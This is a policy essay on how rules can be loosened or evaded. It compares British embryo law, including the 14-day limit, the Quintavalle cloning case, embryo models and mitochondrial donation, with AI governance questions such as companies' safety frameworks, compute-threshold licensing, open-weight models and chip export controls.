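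Refusing to move a limit can lead people to abandon it altogether. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the 14-day limit from its guidelines without replacing it with another number. Hank Greely, the law professor who defends drawing lines where nature provides none, asked, "Is viability the only endpoint?" The HFEA and the Nuffield Council would at least set a new fixed limit, double the old one, after 35 years without change. The public can more easily notice and resist a single large step like this than hundreds of small additions like those made to the testing list.

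### Rules that are hard to change quietly

These cases differ in who can loosen a rule and what they have to do first.

| Rule | Who can loosen it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day limit | Parliament | Pass a new Act |
| Purposes of embryo research | Ministers and Parliament | Draft regulations that both Houses approve |
| Embryo-testing list | An HFEA committee | Find that a condition meets the legal test |
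| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's board | Approve a new version after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI's safeguards, if a rival lowers its own | OpenAI | Confirm the change in risk and announce the adjustment |

Outside control seems to make the biggest difference. The HFEA has wanted a longer limit since 2024 but can't grant one, whereas Anthropic's own board could withdraw the company's promise to pause when Anthropic no longer wanted it. Consulting a trust is better than consulting nobody, but a trust that can only give advice can't make a company keep its promise.

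Publicity does not reliably stop developers from weakening their commitments. Anthropic published each version of its policy, which let critics compare the wording, but it still dropped the promise. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish any important change to their frameworks, with their reasons, within 30 days. That makes it harder to weaken a safeguard unnoticed, but it doesn't give anyone the power to block a change, which may already be in effect by the time the reasons appear.

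Fixed review dates are more useful for licences than for bans. The HFEA's research licences expire, so researchers have to keep making their case. A condition on the testing list stays there unless the committee removes it, and the committee already meets every month and has no room for more meetings, so an outdated permission can stay in place through inaction. A licence for an AI model should therefore expire unless the authority renews it. But a scheduled review of a ban gives every company that dislikes the ban a date to plan its lobbying around. Lawmakers could instead tie the review to new evidence, such as a method for safely testing a capability that nobody could test before.

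A vote protects a limit best when loosening the limit takes an Act, as with the 14-day limit, but tightening it does not. Congress could apply the same principle to companies' own frameworks by letting a developer strengthen a published safeguard at any time but requiring a regulator's consent to weaken it. If a rival released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, the developer could ask to loosen its own, and the regulator could act against the rival instead of granting permission. However, companies would make fewer promises if they couldn't take them back. OpenAI and Anthropic might replace their current commitments with vague ones before the law took effect, so Congress would also have to set a minimum standard for every framework.

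## What escapes by definition or by crossing a border

A ban or licensing requirement that nobody can quietly weaken may still fail if scientists do work its wording doesn't cover, or do the restricted work in another country. British embryo law has faced both problems, and AI law would probably face them sooner.

### Whether a clone is an embryo

The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. No sperm was involved. If somebody made a human embryo this way and the Act didn't cover it, they would need no licence and the 14-day limit wouldn't apply.

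Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance opposed cloning, but he argued in court that the Act didn't cover cloned embryos. In November 2001 the High Court agreed, holding in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* that without fertilisation there was no embryo for the Act to regulate. The ruling left cloning unregulated. Parliament outlawed placing a cloned embryo in a woman within 19 days, but laboratories could still argue that they needed no licence to make one.

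The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002, and the House of Lords upheld that ruling in March 2003. As *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* explains, the Lords read the Act according to its purpose. Parliament had wanted to control live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation because in 1990 it knew of no other way to make them. Legislators and scientists were relieved, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, because the opposite ruling would have left research cloning effectively unregulated.

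ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003) reports that the Lords also held that cloning didn't break the Act's ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, because cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg. So the judges extended the licensing system to cover a new technique but read the ban literally. That seems sensible, because the HFEA could still refuse a bad cloning project, whereas nobody could have permitted a good one if the ban had covered cloning. It also means lawmakers can't count on courts to extend a ban to something they didn't foresee.

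### Embryo models and the voluntary code

Embryo models raise the question of definition again. Researchers grow them from stem cells, which come from embryos or from reprogrammed skin or blood cells. Some imitate one part of an embryo and others most of it. They could let researchers study miscarriage, or test many drugs for harm to early development, without using up donated embryos.

In 2008 Parliament removed the reference to fertilisation from the Act's definition of an embryo, which is now "a live human embryo". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* calls this definition circular but credits it with helping the law to adapt. The HFEA thinks its licensing powers don't extend to embryo models. In *How can we regulate embryo model research without stifling it?* (2024), Emma Cave, the law professor who chaired the Council's review, described that view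 as widely accepted. Even the most complex models differ in structure from embryos, so calling them embryos would strain the ordinary meaning of the word. As models improve, a court might decide otherwise, or ministers could extend the definition by regulation.

The 14-day limit would fit embryo models badly even if it applied to them, because they have no day of fertilisation to count from. Some begin at a stage that an embryo reaches on day 21 or 28, and a single model can have parts that match day 7 and parts that match day 14. In one kind of device, stem cells formed something like the early primitive streak within 48 hours. A researcher could therefore obey a 14-day limit and still have a model far beyond the stage that the limit was meant to prevent.

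In July 2024 two British organisations, Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust, published a voluntary code for research on human embryo models made from stem cells (Cambridge Reproduction's *Code of Practice for the Generation and Use of Human Stem Cell-Based* (2024)). Under the code, researchers submit every project to an oversight committee, which sets a time limit no longer than the research needs. A public register lists the approved projects. The code also forbids placing any model in a woman's womb, or a human model in an animal's. Progress Educational Trust's *UK code of practice for human embryo models* expects scientists to comply because colleagues will press them to and funders will insist. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has since widened its oversight rules and prohibited using models for ectogenesis, or development outside a womb (Progress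 Educational Trust's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*).

The bioethicist Søren Holm objected that the code gave its committee no ethical principles for judging applications, so the committee might only legitimise what scientists already wanted to do. The code does make the committee responsible for developing guidance, whereas the HFEA decides research applications under a list of purposes and a test of necessity that Parliament wrote. A committee that writes its own test while deciding cases would find it harder to resist a persuasive applicant. Nobody could prosecute a privately funded scientist for ignoring the code.

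### Fixed limits inside a flexible scheme

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supported the code but wanted to add fixed limits. It asked Parliament to ban placing a human embryo model in a person or an animal. No British law forbids putting one in an animal.

The Council also proposed an upper threshold for some models, which the code's committee would apply until scientists knew enough to set firmer limits. The threshold is Carnegie stage 23, which embryologists define by anatomy instead of age and which a normal embryo reaches at 56 to 60 days. It would cover three kinds of research:

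- models that might develop a capacity for pain or awareness
- attempts to find out whether a model could be used for reproduction
- models that researchers have genetically altered to prevent pain or awareness, but which would still look human enough to alarm the public

The committee would still set each project the shortest workable limit, so most would have to stop much earlier. The Council considered a general limit of 28 days but thought that critics would call it arbitrary and that it might obstruct research that raised none of these concerns.

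The Council wants a regulatory sandbox introduced later to help regulators find out which embryo models need stricter control. In 2026 Cave wrote for the Progress Educational Trust that the government's proposed Regulating for Growth Bill would create sandbox powers, but that embryo models still had no specific legal framework.

The plan's most debatable feature is its separate rules for embryo models and embryos, which would apply even if scientists could no longer tell the two apart. One researcher would commit a crime by keeping an embryo for 15 days, while another could lawfully grow an indistinguishable model for 40. The Council replies that models have different origins and purposes, and that suddenly treating them as embryos would disrupt useful research. These are good reasons for separate rules while the two are clearly different. But they won't satisfy anyone who thinks an embryo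 deserves protection because of what it could become, since an equivalent model could become the same thing.

Australian law instead defines an embryo broadly, including a model that could develop to the stage at which the primitive streak appears, even if the streak never forms. Research on such a model needs a licence and must stop at 14 days. Official guidance applies the definition to a 2022 blastoid, a model of a very early embryo, but not to a 2023 gastruloid, which lacked some parts of a normally developing embryo.

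Danielle Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, wrote in The House's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that the Australian interpretation had "effectively halted" this research. Hamm was campaigning for Britain to avoid the same result. Some work could also continue without a licence, as the gastruloid example shows. Still, the effect on the more complete models seems to have been severe. The broad definition left few gaps, but it put new research under a time limit designed for something else.

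### Abilities that a rule about training misses

A law that covers only AI models trained with a certain amount of compute may miss abilities that arise later. A business can make a finished model more capable by training it further, giving it longer to work on each question, connecting it to other software or having several copies work together. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) write in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, that AI is moving from breakthroughs in single tasks towards systems that combine models, tools and working environments.

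Suppose a law requires a licence to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. A company downloads a model trained with a quarter of that, connects 20 copies to hacking tools and has them check one another's work. Together, the copies might break into a network that a single copy couldn't. But the company hasn't trained anything, so it doesn't need a licence.

A court would find this gap harder to close than the one in Quintavalle's case, because the precision that makes a numerical limit easy to enforce also makes it hard to extend. The Lords could say that Parliament mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other method, but a judge could not easily read 10^26 as a quarter of 10^26, or "train" as including connecting a model to other software.

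Qiao and colleagues avoid the problem because they define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no fixed compute threshold. Their definition covers systems built on the most capable models, and its boundary can change with a system's tools and permissions. It would probably include the 20 copies. But a developer can't look up whether its system is at the frontier, so a criminal ban would need a more definite test. If lawmakers instead covered every system that might contribute to a dangerous ability, they could repeat Australia's mistake and restrict ordinary business software.

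A broad definition is safer in a licensing law than in a ban, because the authority can exempt harmless systems or approve them quickly. Lawmakers could also copy the power in the 1990 Act that lets ministers extend the definition of an embryo by regulation. A minister could then bring a new kind of AI system under the law without waiting for a court case or a new Act. Parliament should have to approve each extension, because otherwise companies could not predict which of their products might need a licence next.

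### Four approaches to mitochondrial donation

Even a perfect definition has no legal force in a country that hasn't adopted it. Britain, the United States, Australia and Mexico took different approaches to mitochondrial donation and learned different amounts about its safety.

| Country | Rule | Evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|
| UK | A licence for the clinic and approval for each patient | Eight births reported in 2025, with plans to monitor the children |
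| United States | A budget clause that stops the regulator from considering applications | Laboratory results but no authorised treatment |
| Australia | Separate licences for research, a clinical trial and general use | A trial is required before general use |
| Mexico | No law specifically about the technique | One birth, with little follow-up |

The American ban works by blocking a licensing system. Clinics need the FDA's permission to try the treatment, but since December 2015 Congress has included a clause in the FDA's annual budget that forbids it to consider applications involving embryos with heritable genetic changes. The FDA takes this to include mitochondrial donation, and must treat any such application as not received. Congress has to renew the clause every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee soon put it back.

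The clause doesn't forbid privately funded laboratory research. American groups produced 26 of the 31 stem cell lines in the HFEA's 2016 review, including four of the five that reverted. Much of the evidence that reversion could occur therefore came from American laboratories, although the law prevented anyone in the United States from finding out what happened in patients.

John Zhang, who led the New York team that treated a patient in Mexico, told New Scientist that Mexico had "no rules". But two legal scholars, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, argued in 2017 that Mexico's general regulations on health research did apply. If they are right, Zhang's team escaped those regulations because nobody enforced them.

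The baby was born in April 2016, so Zhang must have transferred the embryo in 2015, before Congress passed the clause. Contrary to some accounts, then, the team didn't go abroad to escape the American ban. The FDA could still have considered an application at that time, though it might well have refused. Going abroad let the team avoid a licensing system, and it would have worked equally well against a ban. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique in the United States.

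Zhang's treatment produced little evidence. His team reported in a 2017 paper that 2% to 9% of the boy's mitochondrial DNA was mutant, depending on the tissue, and that he was healthy at seven months. The boy's parents then declined further testing unless it was medically necessary. The Newcastle clinic's published results, by contrast, cover eight children.

The clearest case of reversion in a child comes from Greece. Doctors there ran a registered trial of spindle transfer as a treatment for infertility, a use that Britain forbids, and reported on six children in 2023. One child had between 30% and 60% of their mitochondrial DNA from the mother, although the embryo had carried less than 1%. The mother had no mitochondrial disease to pass on, but the same change could have been dangerous if she had. The trial produced evidence that Britain's rules would have prevented, and Britain could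 use it because the doctors had registered the trial and published the results.

Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022, beginning with laboratory research and a clinical trial. Clinics can't offer it generally until ministers make further regulations. This lets Australia allow the treatment only as part of research, a power the HFEA lacks for most new fertility treatments. The process is also slow, as the first licence came in 2025 and covered only research and training.

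### Models that anyone can download

Zhang had to take an embryo to Mexico, and the patient had to travel there. People can download an open-weight AI model from another country even if their own country bans it.

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models. Companies elsewhere publish weights too. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo had passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

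That gap limits what any one country can achieve by refusing a licence or imposing a ban. If open models reach the same ability nine months later, the refusal gains about nine months. That time could be well worth having if software companies use it to repair flaws, or hospitals use it to prepare for an epidemic. But the protection is temporary unless the countries whose companies publish the weights agree to the same limit.

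Within its borders, a country can still forbid developers to publish weights, stop cloud companies from running a banned model, and prosecute businesses that build products with it. These powers should work fairly well against harms that need a large, visible service, such as an app that manipulates millions of customers. They offer much less protection against a biological weapon, because one criminal with a private copy of the model could be enough.

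Most governments are poorly prepared for this. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in the area that includes open-model governance. The United States has also removed the export-control category for AI model weights that it created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That category had not covered published weights, and the government had never enforced the controls that included it.

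### Chips that a company can rent

A government may be able to influence foreign developers by controlling something they need. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented the same chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes a congressman, Michael Lawler, complaining that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. In effect, the companies had escaped both by definition and by crossing a border, since they used chips located abroad and none had to enter China.

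A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre worldwide that gives substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

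The threshold for data centres is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. This equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only five or six weeks to perform 10^24. A Chinese company below the threshold therefore couldn't train the largest models in a reasonable time, but it could exceed the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

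The company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting a large training run across several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a single unit. It might still be able to use unconnected sites for separate jobs, such as running finished models. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost overseas access entirely. So the rule could slow future models considerably, but it wouldn't affect those already published.

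Enforcement depends on other countries. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore and Malaysia have both been investigating. The United States can pressure countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports. Most other governments couldn't do the same, because they don't control a product that AI developers everywhere need.

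The rule is also a poor model for safety licensing because it depends on where a company is headquartered, not on what its AI can do, so it restricts a careful Chinese developer but not a reckless American one. American chip policy can also change quickly. In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*). That flexibility is useful in trade negotiations, but other countries would hesitate to rely on such a changeable policy for a lasting limit on dangerous AI.

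### How embryos differ from AI

Every mitochondrial donation treatment needs a donor's eggs, a skilled embryologist and a pregnancy. The HFEA approved only a few dozen patients in about eight years, so even a serious mistake would have affected few children before doctors could notice it. But copying an AI model takes almost no effort, so if an authority wrongly let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, there could be thousands of copies before anyone reported a problem.

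The physical harm from a bad fertility treatment also falls on few people, mainly the child, the parents and perhaps the child's descendants. Opponents of embryo research count each destroyed embryo as a death. But nobody in Britain became less safe when Zhang treated a patient in Mexico, so Britain could keep its own rules and learn from the result. An AI model released in one country could help someone attack a hospital in another. Strict national rules therefore protect people much less from AI than from unsafe fertility treatment, and agreement between countries matters more.

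Embryo science also moved slowly enough for courts and expert panels to deliberate. Judges took 16 months to settle whether the Act covered clones, and the delay did little damage because no British laboratory had yet cloned a human embryo. If a similar dispute arose over a new kind of AI system, several generations of models could appear before it was settled. An AI authority would need the power to make a temporary decision within days, while the courts considered the definition.

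AI regulators have one advantage over the HFEA, because the leading developers are easier to find than a clinic that wants to avoid attention. An embryologist can work in a few small rooms almost anywhere, but training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. This advantage will shrink if better training methods let developers reach dangerous abilities with far fewer chips.
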